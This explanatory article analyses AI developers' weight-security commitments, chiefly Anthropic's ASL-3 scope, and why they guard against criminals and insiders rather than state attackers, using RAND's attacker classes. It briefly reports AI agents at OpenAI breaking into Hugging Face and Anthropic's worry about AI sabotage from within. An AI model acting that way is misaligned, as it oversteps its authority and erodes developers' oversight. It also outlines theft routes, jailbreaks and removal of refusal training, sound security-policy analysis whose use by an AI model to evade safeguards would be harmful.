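# Why CBRN-triggered security for AI model weights targets non-state rather than state attackers

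## What are model weights, and how are their possible thieves ranked?

Several AI companies have promised to guard their most capable models more closely once those models might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has published the best-documented promise of this kind. Its ASL-3 security standard, in force for its stronger models since May 2025, calls for strong protection against theft by criminals, terrorists and others without government backing. The standard doesn't cover state operations aimed at the company, even though governments have the most money and skill for such a theft.

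### What a thief would take

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights using a huge body of text until the model's output becomes useful. The trained weights then contain nearly all of the model's abilities.

According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, a thief would want a model's weights more than anything else its developer owns, because whoever has them can skip training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, on top of the data and engineering methods it required. The thief would still need computing power to run the model, which RAND priced at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of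 a word). The thief would also need the model's architecture, the layout into which the weights fit, but might be able to work that out from the weights themselves.

Weights are also easier to defend than most secrets. They run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them the way an engineer can memorise a design idea, and copying them takes time. Anthropic uses this delay by restricting the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights, so that a theft in progress should show up as unusual traffic.

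In ordinary use, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls. Users' questions and the model's answers pass through these servers, so the developer can add safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes many of them. Separate programs called classifiers read what goes in and what comes out, and block dangerous answers about chemistry and biology. Staff manually vet any users they exempt from this blocking. The company pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across many questions, and then works to fix the weakness. It can also close the account of anyone who breaks its rules. None of these safeguards are part of the weights, so they don't apply to a thief who runs a copy on other computers.

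Refusals are a partial exception. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and because that training changes the weights, a stolen copy will refuse them too. But someone able to train the model further can soon train this behaviour away. Anthropic filters the data that customers use for further training and tests whether the model has become less harmless, and its evaluators work with versions of Claude that have no safeguards. A thief could try to produce such a version without any oversight. RAND therefore judges that misuse "without restrictions or monitoring" becomes "eminently feasible" once someone has the weights.

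The developer also cannot take a stolen copy back. If Anthropic later discovers a jailbreak and retrains its classifiers, the fix applies only to the machines Anthropic controls. In 2024, RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day had leaked irreversibly, citing incidents at Meta and the French company Mistral. Some developers publish their weights on purpose, and guarding any particular copy of these open-weight models has no value.

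### How a safety framework decides when protection must rise

Strong security is expensive and slows research, so a company has reason to reserve it for the models that need it. Anthropic first set out a way to do this in its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic explained in a 2024 post, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, that it based these levels on the biosafety levels used in laboratories. A program that only plays chess would be at ASL-1, and higher levels require stricter protective measures.

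Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines the two parts of the mechanism. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the existing protection would leave too much risk. A required safeguard is the higher standard of protection that must apply once a model reaches that level.

Safeguards come in two kinds. Deployment standards govern how people use the model, and security standards govern who can get at the weights. A threshold may raise one without the other: under version 2.2, a model able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic would need ASL-3 security but not the ASL-3 deployment measures. For weapons, the policy contained two thresholds:

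- **CBRN-3** is the ability to help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. It requires ASL-3 protection of both kinds, with the security half aimed at non-state thieves.
- **CBRN-4** is the ability to give substantial uplift to moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams. (Uplift is the increase in what someone can do with a model compared with what they could do without it.) Anthropic expected this to require ASL-4 protection, whose details it had yet to write.

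Anthropic's policy requires a full round of tests when a model is notably stronger than the last one fully tested. It defines this as a fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better methods) or six months of accumulated refinements. The testers then try to show that the model falls well short of the threshold. If they cannot, the company treats the threshold as crossed, applies the higher standard, and checks whether the model might need the standard above that as well.

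Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed that level of protection, though it had not established that it did. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2, which is meant to stop opportunistic thieves. The original trigger for ASL-3 was therefore a failure to prove safety, which is much weaker than a finding that the model could help a novice obtain a weapon.

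Frameworks of this type served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic rewrote its own policy in February 2026 and added regular risk reports, but at the time it still kept its stronger models under ASL-3 protection.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

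Calling model weights "highly protected" means little without saying which attackers they are protected against. After interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, RAND's researchers sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matched each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should stop it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints both sets of definitions and extends the approach from weights to the know-how behind AI models.

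| Attacker class | Staff and time | Budget for the operation | Plain example | Answering security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur | One person with limited security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | A hobbyist trying ready-made tools on any company that comes up | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunist | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | A freelance hacker looking for an easy target | SL2: likely stops most such efforts |
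| OC3: crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider with fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | A ransomware gang, a well-funded terrorist group, a corporate spy or an angry employee | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
| OC4: standard state operation | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | A foreign intelligence agency working through its normal list of targets | SL4: likely stops most standard operations |
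| OC5: top-priority state operation | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | A leading power that wants one company's weights above almost anything else | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most of them |

The classes describe operations more than organisations. RAND estimated that the most capable states can each run over a hundred OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations those states care about most. The boundaries between classes are points on a continuous scale, so a rich gang and a poor intelligence service may look much alike to a defender. Insiders share a class with gangs because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures differ. Anthropic does not follow that grouping exactly, since it leaves sophisticated insiders, along with states, outside the scope of ASL-3.

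The budget column is a little misleading. The budget rises only tenfold from OC3 to OC4, a smaller proportional increase than from OC2 to OC3. The bigger change is in access to things that a criminal cannot easily buy, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications.

Expert estimates in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* give some idea of where this matters. The experts considered 38 methods of attack and scored each from 1 to 5 for the chance that a single operation would succeed with it against an average technology company. A score of 1 means at most a 20 percent chance and a score of 5 means more than 80 percent. For some familiar methods, gangs and states come out close together:

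| Method | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking employees into giving access | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired by the company | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Evading physical access controls | 1 | 3 | 5 |

RAND counted eight attack methods that are probably infeasible for the three lower classes but feasible for states, although its printed scores show nine. Defending against states means dealing with all of these methods, which a defender worried only about gangs can ignore.

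The scores are rough because most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and they agreed much less about what states can do than about what criminals can. The hypothetical target had only basic security, well below what ASL-3 requires. RAND warned that its assessments might understate the threat from states, because most of their advanced operations never become public.

"Protection against states" can mean either SL4 or SL5, which require very different levels of security. An OC5 operation may have a hundred times the budget of an OC4 one. RAND asked for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL4, a developer isolates the stored weights, uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave, and stops trusting ordinary software at the critical points. At SL5, the weights sit on a network with no outside connection except when the model is serving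 users, everyone who approaches them is supervised, and the company builds its own hardware and software or buys from extremely reliable suppliers. RAND said an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most of the attacks it faces, but for SL5 it said only that such a claim would be plausible, and in 2024 it judged that level not yet possible to achieve.

### Why CBRN now mostly means biology

The range of weapons that triggers the rule has narrowed since 2025. CBRN covers four kinds of weapon that have little in common for someone trying to make them. An AI model supplies knowledge, so it can greatly speed up a weapons project only where lack of knowledge is the main obstacle. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that this is much truer of chemical and biological weapons than of radiological and nuclear ones, where access to materials is the tighter limit. It therefore restricted its analysis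 to chemical and biological weapons "for the time being", while continuing to work with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks.

Of the remaining pair, it gives priority to biological agents that could cause a pandemic. An agent that spreads from person to person could do enormous damage after a single release, so even a few attempts pose a serious risk. Anthropic cited estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and would cut world economic output by $13.8 trillion by 2024. A chemical weapon harms only the people it reaches, so an attacker would probably need many separate attacks to cause a catastrophe, and the early ones would give the authorities a chance to step in.

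This ranking is Anthropic's judgement, informed by advice from the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its evidence on scale comes from past pandemics, since terrorist attacks with chemical or biological weapons have so far been rare and have caused limited casualties. But the focus on biology is common across the industry, and Anthropic has observed that every safety framework from a leading AI developer refers to biological risk.

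The names of the thresholds changed along with the focus. CBRN-3 became CB-1, the lower biological threshold. A summary of one of Anthropic's 2026 model assessments, *CB Threat Models*, gives the newer wording of CB-1, which still refers to the novice with a science degree but mentions only chemical and biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". CBRN-4 became CB-2, the higher biological threshold, which concerns teams backed by experts making novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did. Anthropic revised CB-2 again in May 2026.

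## Whom does Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard cover, and whom does it leave out?

Anthropic defined the scope of the ASL-3 security standard in section 4.2 of version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025. That version is no longer in force, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. But version 2.2 applied to the first models Anthropic released under ASL-3, and it is unusually specific about which attackers the company does and doesn't promise to stop.

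### Who is in and who is out

The standard requires Anthropic to show that it is "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It defines "most" by listing which attackers are in scope and which are not. Those in scope are hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause), criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. State-sponsored programmes are also in scope, provided they use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques".

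The standard excludes state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example through "novel attack chains or insider compromise". An attack chain is a series of weaknesses that an intruder exploits to get from outside a network to what they want to steal. The policy also excludes, without naming them, about ten non-state groups that have the resources or backing of a state and can build new attack chains from zero-days, which are flaws that a software maker doesn't yet know about.

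Governments therefore appear on both lists, depending on how they attack. Anthropic promises strong protection against an intelligence service that scans the whole internet for servers lacking a well-known update and happens to find one of the company's, but not against the same service if it spends a year studying Anthropic's systems and builds a new way in. This distinction makes sense as a guide to how much defence to build, but it would be hard to apply to a particular break-in, because a defender sees the intrusion long before it knows who was behind it or how determined they were.

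Anthropic's list of covered attackers includes employees, but a footnote excludes some of them. Anthropic divides insiders by their access to systems that process model weights. A "basic" insider has no access, standing or temporary, while a "sophisticated" insider has standing access or can request temporary access. The labels don't depend on skill, so a careless researcher with standing access counts as sophisticated. Anthropic promises "robust controls" against basic insiders, but the standard doesn't cover sophisticated insiders or any insider whom a state has compromised.

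The size of this gap depends on how many people at Anthropic have or can request access to those systems, and the policy doesn't give a number.

Anthropic described the boundary a little more loosely when it put the standard into effect. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) excludes from the standard "nation-state attackers" and actors at the level of an advanced persistent threat, the security industry's term for a skilled group that gets into a network and stays there. Many more than ten groups might fit that description. The report refers readers to the policy for the distinction between kinds of insider, and the policy is the better guide to what Anthropic committed to.

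### The reason Anthropic gives

Anthropic says it excludes both targeted state operations and the ten well-resourced groups because further testing "should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm".

The testing in question is the follow-up assessment of whether a model raised to ASL-3 needs the standard above it. For weapons, Anthropic had to show that the model fell well short of CBRN-4, the threshold that concerns help to state programmes. Put together, the reasoning goes like this:

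1. A model at the lower threshold greatly helps people with basic technical training.
2. A state that could mount a targeted theft already has trained people, so the same model adds little to what it can do.
3. If the model did add something substantial, the follow-up assessment should reveal it.
4. Anthropic would then treat the model as having crossed the higher threshold, for which it expected to require ASL-4.

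The exclusion therefore depends on a prediction about each new model and would lapse for any model that failed the follow-up assessment. Anthropic reported that it had assessed Claude Opus 4, the first model to which this condition applied, and determined that it did not need ASL-4 protection.

The clause concerns only what the thieves themselves could do with a model. That may not be a sound basis for deciding how well to guard the model, because a state might, for instance, pass the weights on to others.

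### How the wording changed between 2023 and 2025

The first version of the policy also included some protection against states. In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) committed to security that would make non-state attackers unlikely to succeed and keep states from stealing the weights "without significant expense". An appendix called for "some defense against state-level attackers". Anthropic never specified how much expense was "significant", so an outsider would have struggled to tell whether it had kept the commitment. Still, the commitment gave Anthropic a reason to make theft harder for states.

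Other parts of the later rule were already in place. Anthropic expected AI to raise the danger from non-state attackers first. In a footnote, it excluded the roughly ten groups with state-level resources. It left measures to keep those groups, or states, from becoming more destructive to higher safety levels.

Version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, replaced the general aim with the two lists and dropped the phrase about expense. Anthropic's changelog says the new version "clarified which actors are in and out of scope". That is fair for most of the groups, since "non-state attackers" had been vague, but for states the commitment itself changed. Anthropic took on a firm duty to defend against their untargeted campaigns and dropped its weak duty to defend against their targeted operations. The practical loss may have been small, because almost anything that stops a criminal gang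 also takes a state some time and money to overcome.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* already excluded states from the ASL-3 security standard, on the ground that further testing should show they would gain little. But the company was still working out which capabilities would require ASL-4, so there was no threshold to test against. Version 2.1 added one, CBRN-4, on 31 March 2025. No model was under ASL-3 in the meantime, so its absence had no consequences.

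The last change before the standard came into use concerned insiders. In version 2.0, Anthropic had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, as defined by their access, and all state-compromised ones. Some invented cases show the difference:

| Case | Version 2.0 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A salesperson with no access to weight systems tries to copy the weights | In scope | In scope |
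| A gang tricks an engineer who has access into giving up a password | In scope | In scope |
| An engineer who has access steals the weights out of anger | In scope | Out of scope |
| A gang bribes an engineer who has access | In scope | Unclear: the gang is in scope, the engineer is not |
| A foreign intelligence agency recruits the engineer | Out of scope | Out of scope |

Anthropic called this change a "minor revision" to a footnote, but it reverses whether the standard covers an angry engineer acting alone, with no state involved.

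In the changelog to version 2.2, Anthropic defended the change by arguing that the danger at the lower weapons threshold comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak is more likely to lead to this than a theft is, because anyone can copy the jailbreak once it is public. The company also reasoned that few employees could steal the weights, so leaving them out hardly changes the total risk. At the AI research threshold, which also required ASL-3 security, Anthropic worried mainly about AI systems sabotaging its work from within, which doesn't require a theft either.

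The argument about jailbreaks addresses how likely each route is, but not how much harm a theft would do. Anthropic was more concerned about that harm in its activation report, published the same month. Producing a weapon takes long, repeated exchanges with a model, and Anthropic noted that stolen weights would allow this kind of "persistent and unfettered access". A jailbreak spreads more easily than stolen weights, but Anthropic can patch it.

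Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, eight days after the revision took effect. During final preparations, the company may have noticed that a footnote was stricter than it thought the risk required. A less flattering explanation is that its controls met the new wording but not the old. Neither the changelog nor the activation report settles this. If the controls did fall short of the old wording, then without the revision Anthropic's policy would have required it to put equally strong interim measures in place and, if those failed too, to delete the weights.

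### The controls Anthropic put in place

The standard sets a result and leaves most of the means to the company. Anthropic has to map the likely threats, build defences around the weights, monitor its systems, arrange independent audits and document how the same criteria apply on its partners' machines. In its activation report it considered six lines of attack:

- employees' laptops and phones
- the outside software and suppliers that Anthropic relies on
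- its offices and the people in them
- servers in the cloud
- legitimate accounts with limited access that an intruder manages to extend
- the final copying of data to the outside

The company added more than 100 controls to deal with these. Of the few it singled out, the following three relate most directly to the weights.

An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A thief who has stolen one engineer's password still lacks the key and the second person's approval. These requirements also make it harder for an engineer to steal the weights alone, even though the standard doesn't cover that case. Anthropic doesn't promise to stop the attackers it excludes, but they still face many of the same defences.

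Software allowlisting lets company devices run only programs that Anthropic has approved, so a malicious attachment that an employee opens by mistake should fail to start. Anthropic says that allowlisting and device-monitoring software together block "less sophisticated malware", which suits a standard aimed mostly at non-state attackers.

Anthropic regards its cap on outgoing traffic as the most experimental of its main controls. A lower cap makes stealing a model's weights take longer. If the weights take up two terabytes and outgoing traffic is limited to one megabyte a second, copying them would take about 23 days. At 100 megabytes a second, it would take under six hours, which might fit into one night when few people are watching. These numbers are illustrative, since Anthropic has published neither the sizes of its models nor its limits.

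The delay is useful only if someone notices the traffic in time. A thief could stay well under the limit to try to blend in, but at 0.1 megabytes per second the same copy would take more than seven months, and the weights might be out of date by then. A limit on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from carrying off a storage drive, and it has to hold in all of the many places from which the company serves its models.

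In May 2025 the limits were still "preliminary". Anthropic expected that "over time" they would become tight enough to make it very hard for a thief to finish stealing the weights before being noticed, even after breaking into much of the company's network. It also said it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection, a measure that RAND places at its highest security level.

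Other measures protect the software around the weights. Programmers must sign their changes cryptographically, and some changes need extra reviewers. Claude helps review routine changes. In October 2024, Anthropic also published plans to use fake model weights as bait and to search its offices regularly for listening devices. Nobody has a legitimate reason to touch the fake weights, so any attempt to do so strongly suggests an intruder.

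Anthropic had expected the standard to require 5 to 10 percent of its staff to work on security or related tasks, and at activation the share was 5.2 percent. Outside auditors had reviewed an earlier design of the controls and suggested important improvements. The company said its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect", and it was still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses.

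### What Anthropic reported in 2026

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic counted controls against weight theft among its ASL-3 protections. It rated the risk that its models would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". That rating covers the whole path to a weapon, including jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how secure the weights are.

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary with the same name as the company's document, reports that Anthropic still aims its ASL-3 protections at cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, and still leaves out sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use new zero-day chains. According to the commentary, Anthropic also states that no leading AI developer, including itself, can currently stop attackers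 of that kind.

This admission is consistent with meeting ASL-3, which never covered those attackers. In 2025 the policy excluded them on the grounds that they would gain little from a stolen model, whereas here Anthropic reported that no developer could keep them out.

Anthropic's August report lists ten controls, including the three main ones from 2025, hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts, and a rule that rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but redacted them in the public version and didn't indicate which six. There are good reasons not to publish one's weak points, but readers therefore can't tell whether, for example, the limits on outbound data are now tight or still preliminary.

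Anthropic also expects the task to get harder, for three reasons that the commentary summarises. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies. AI models and the attackers who use them are becoming more capable faster than defences are improving. And as the company closes off other ways of extracting a model's abilities, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. The weights are also becoming more valuable. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) highlighted the company's disclosure, in the same report, that it had developed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

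Two incidents from the August report give some support to Anthropic's view that there are easier ways to get access to an unguarded model than stealing it. In one, in April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to several models. They had access for about two weeks to one of these, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of finding out.

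In the other, much larger incident, about 50,000 people who rated Claude's answers for outside vendors used Anthropic's models without the classifiers that block dangerous biology content. This lasted eleven months from May 2025. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no sign of worrying misuse. No weights were stolen in either incident, and stronger weight security would not have prevented them.

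### Do the cloud companies' own staff count?

The best-known challenge to Anthropic's compliance concerns the companies that host its models. Claude runs in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights are on machines that Anthropic doesn't own. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, described the problem there in November 2025 in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*.

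Habryka noted that the standard covers corporate espionage teams. If a senior executive at one of the three companies ordered such a team to take the weights, he argued, it would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could alter the access logs or redirect traffic to another computer. Someone with physical control of a machine can usually find a way to read its memory. Habryka pointed out that Anthropic had published a paper on protections against this, most of which are not yet standard practice in data centres. He also argued that the standard's exclusions would not apply to such a team, because it would have no state behind it and would need no zero-days. If the well-resourced groups that the standard excludes included Amazon and Google, there would surely be more than ten of them.

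He didn't think such a theft was likely. He gave roughly even odds that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about 6 percent that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He complained that Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against an attack it probably couldn't stop.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions, but he couldn't discuss particular partners. In a second reply, someone Habryka calls only "Holden" said this threat was out of scope because the May 2025 revision had excluded sophisticated insiders. This is evidently Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic and wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had led the development of the version that replaced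 it. Karnofsky wasn't yet at the company when it made its original commitments, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay on that rewrite.

The two men then disagreed about what "insider" meant. Karnofsky used it for anyone with authorised access, including people at partner companies, and cited a US government definition. Habryka said that he and everyone he had asked took it to mean Anthropic's own staff. On his reading, the exclusion covered perhaps 50 to 100 people. He thought the number would be 2,000 to 3,000 if the exclusion extended to everyone at the cloud companies with access to the footnote's "systems that process model weights".

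Karnofsky answered that he had meant only people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that he wasn't sure why the footnote was broader. This narrower exclusion brought back the original problem, because most data-centre staff have no such authorisation and would therefore be in scope. Karnofsky accepted this. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them too, but he added that the judgement wasn't his to make and that he didn't know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls.

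Habryka has the better case on the wording. The footnote is attached to "internal employees", which would be an odd term for a technician at Amazon. The policy also requires Anthropic to show how it meets the standard on partners' machines, and the activation report lists "insider threat protections" among the controls those partners must have. That requirement would make little sense if the standard didn't cover the partners' staff.

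It doesn't follow that Anthropic broke its promise. Habryka inferred that the data centres were weak from public information, such as the number of regions where customers can use Claude, while Clinton and Karnofsky vouched for protections they couldn't describe. A forum argument between outsiders and employees can't resolve the matter, though an independent audit of the partners' sites could.

The possibility didn't worry Karnofsky much, because at this level of capability he was mainly concerned about individuals and small groups of terrorists. He thought it enough to have security that "screens off most opportunistic attackers", which is close to what Anthropic asks of ASL-2, the weaker standard. This was his personal view, and he acknowledged that stronger models might change it. He said he would press for clearer wording in the next version of the policy, but he had also come to doubt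 that a company should commit to this much detail in advance.

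## Do other companies and regulators draw the line in the same place?

Google draws the line in nearly the same place as Anthropic and gives a similar reason. OpenAI lists the defences it will build but doesn't say which outsiders they are meant to stop. xAI, which makes the Grok models, says it plans for state attackers regardless of what its models can do in biology. None of the three commits to protection against states in response to a biological capability. Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have mostly left companies to decide which attackers to guard against.

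OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April of that year, and the company still applied it in September 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, published in April. xAI's current framework (2026) took effect on 30 June. The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

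| Document | Biological capability that raises weight security | Thieves named | RAND level | Higher biological tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | Only "external and internal adversaries" | None | Yes, but it mentions experts, not states |
| Google | Help to people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Insiders and well-resourced non-state outsiders | "2+", meaning SL2 with additions | None |
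| xAI | None | Sophisticated non-state actors, insiders, state-sponsored actors and others it can foresee | None | None |
| EU Code of Practice | None | Non-state outsiders, insiders and others the developer expects | None | None |

Anthropic has a clause excluding targeted state operations. OpenAI and Google have no such clause, but they don't promise to stop states at the biological threshold either.

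### Google's version of the argument

Google's threshold covers all four kinds of CBRN weapon, and Google measures a model's help against a world without generative AI. It accepts that a theft or leak at this level "could be highly damaging", because some of these weapons are hard to defend against. But it argues that the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be capable of an attack at OC3, RAND's class for crime syndicates and insiders.

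Anthropic and Google both focus on attackers who could steal a model and would gain much from it, but they exclude different attackers. Anthropic excludes states because, although they could steal a model, they already have trained people and would gain less from it. Google excludes operations at the OC3 level because it expects the people who need the most help to lack the skill to carry one out.

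Taken strictly, Google's reasoning supports only SL2, the level meant to stop professional opportunists. Google goes somewhat further. In April 2026 it raised the recommended level to "2+", which starts from SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Its examples include:

- a team dedicated to insider risk
- background checks for staff with sensitive access
- checks of training data for signs of tampering
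- a search for intruders around the clock
- practice attacks that imitate well-resourced groups, including advanced persistent threats

Google's defenders may use practice attacks to prepare for advanced persistent threats, which Anthropic excluded when it activated ASL-3, but these exercises are not a promise to stop such threats. Google also includes insiders, without Anthropic's exception for employees who can access the weights.

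It is hard to say which company requires stronger security. Anthropic promises to be "highly protected" against most attackers, while Google describes measures "designed to address risks" from the thieves it lists, and neither gives a success rate. Google also says it has adopted the goals of RAND's security levels without committing to the specific measures in RAND's report.

Google's levels are also recommendations to the whole industry, and Google may decide that weaker security is adequate for its own models. It can do so if that security matches what other developers give similar models, or if it judges that publishing the weights would do more good than harm. Google reasons that guarding one model closely achieves little when an equally capable one is easy to get.

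Google has no higher biological threshold, so a model that could help a state laboratory develop a new kind of weapon would trigger no security level above 2+ under its biological rules. In April 2026, Google added a lower threshold for attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm", but it recommends no security level for it.

### OpenAI's list of controls

OpenAI raises weight security when a model reaches what it calls High capability in biology and chemistry. A model reaches that level if it gives "novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI is concerned about an increase in terrorist attacks "by non-state actors".

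OpenAI therefore names non-state actors as possible users of the weapon, but not as possible thieves of the model. Its security appendix mentions only adversaries inside and outside the company.

OpenAI's framework includes a test that could support a rule aimed at non-state thieves, but OpenAI doesn't use it to set the level of security. The framework tracks a danger only if it is "net new", which means that the actor in question couldn't cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools. Help to a novice easily passes this test, but help to a state with an established weapons programme often wouldn't.

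The appendix instead lists practices that OpenAI will require for High models. Staff get access only to what they need for their work and must use strong multi-factor authentication. Several people must approve changes to critical infrastructure. Security staff are on call at all hours, and outside auditors check the controls. OpenAI aligns these practices with general standards such as ISO 27001 and FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services.

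A list like this is easier to audit than a promise about attackers, since an auditor can see whether several people approved a change. But an outsider can't tell from the list how strong the security has to be. A company that can stop only a lone hacker and one that can stop a large criminal gang might both tick every item. OpenAI also requires internal threat models that identify its adversaries, so it may have ranked them privately.

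The biological threshold has affected OpenAI's security. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had set out plans for additional security controls in June 2025, when its models were approaching High capability in biology.

The level above High is called Critical. In biology, a model reaches it by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or by carrying out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. OpenAI doesn't say whether the expert works for a government or a terrorist group. It commits to halting further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, noted that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out what those safeguards and controls would be.

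The rule was first used in 2026, over hacking, and the "halt" was partial and short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra was the first model the company had rated Critical, which OpenAI had suspected since early August. Over the summer, it paused some training for two weeks after its own AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted a large training run on 28 August. By the time it confirmed the rating, it considered the new safeguards good enough for release.

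Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) listed stronger protection and encryption of model weights among the measures OpenAI introduced during Astra's development. But OpenAI wrote little about theft in its own announcements. It discussed two ways Astra might cause severe harm, through malicious users and through unauthorised actions by the model itself. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described security measures as limits on "what AI systems can access or affect", which concerns containing a model. OpenAI did not specify in either announcement which thieves the stronger weight protection was meant to stop.

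A Critical rating in biology might also bring stronger weight security, but OpenAI hasn't committed to stopping state attackers at that level. In August it said it would revise the framework, and it could then specify which attackers it aims to stop.

### Where xAI and Meta mention states

xAI says it will maintain a documented "Security Goal" that identifies the attackers its defences are designed for, and will review it at least once a year. State-sponsored actors are on the list. On paper this goes further than Anthropic's or Google's rules for biology.

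xAI doesn't say whether it aims to stop most state operations, make them expensive, or merely consider them when planning. The measures it describes include encrypted weights, access based on an employee's role, and real-time monitoring for unauthorised transfers. OpenAI has similar controls but doesn't mention states. Anthropic admits that no leading developer can yet stop state attackers with new zero-day chains, so xAI's list of threats is better read as what it takes into account than as evidence of what it can defeat.

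xAI does not tie the security of its weights to biology either. It deals with biological risk mainly by controlling what users can get from the model. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) describes training Grok to refuse dangerous tasks, blocking harmful requests before they reach the model, and monitoring users after release. Of these safeguards, only the refusal training would carry over to a stolen copy. In an outside test, Grok 4.6 refused 59.2 percent of hazardous biological tasks disguised as ordinary research.

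Meta also mentions states, but as possible users of a model. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta considers state and non-state actors, both highly skilled and less skilled, when it works out how a catastrophe might happen. Its thresholds depend on whether a model would contribute substantially to such a scenario, so a model that greatly helped a skilled government team could count as dangerous even if it did little for a novice. That doesn't mean Meta guards its weights against that government, because the thresholds concern who might misuse a model, not who might steal it.

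### Why Google asks for more when AI research is at stake

Google does recommend a level that RAND designed to stop states, but for a model that can automate AI research. It sets a level for each dangerous capability and gives a reason:

| Capability | Level | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help with CBRN weapons | 2+ | The people who would gain most are unlikely to manage an OC3 theft |
| Help with major cyberattacks | 2+ | Automated defence and social adaptation can limit the harm, so the cost of more security isn't justified |
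| Large-scale manipulation of people | 2+ | Harm builds up slowly and society can defend itself |
| Substantial acceleration of AI progress | 3 | A thief could advance to stronger models, though much of the benefit comes from the systems around the model |
| Full automation of any AI research team at Google | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far greater capabilities |

Google doesn't name states in its entry on automated research, but it does say that its numbered levels follow RAND's goals.

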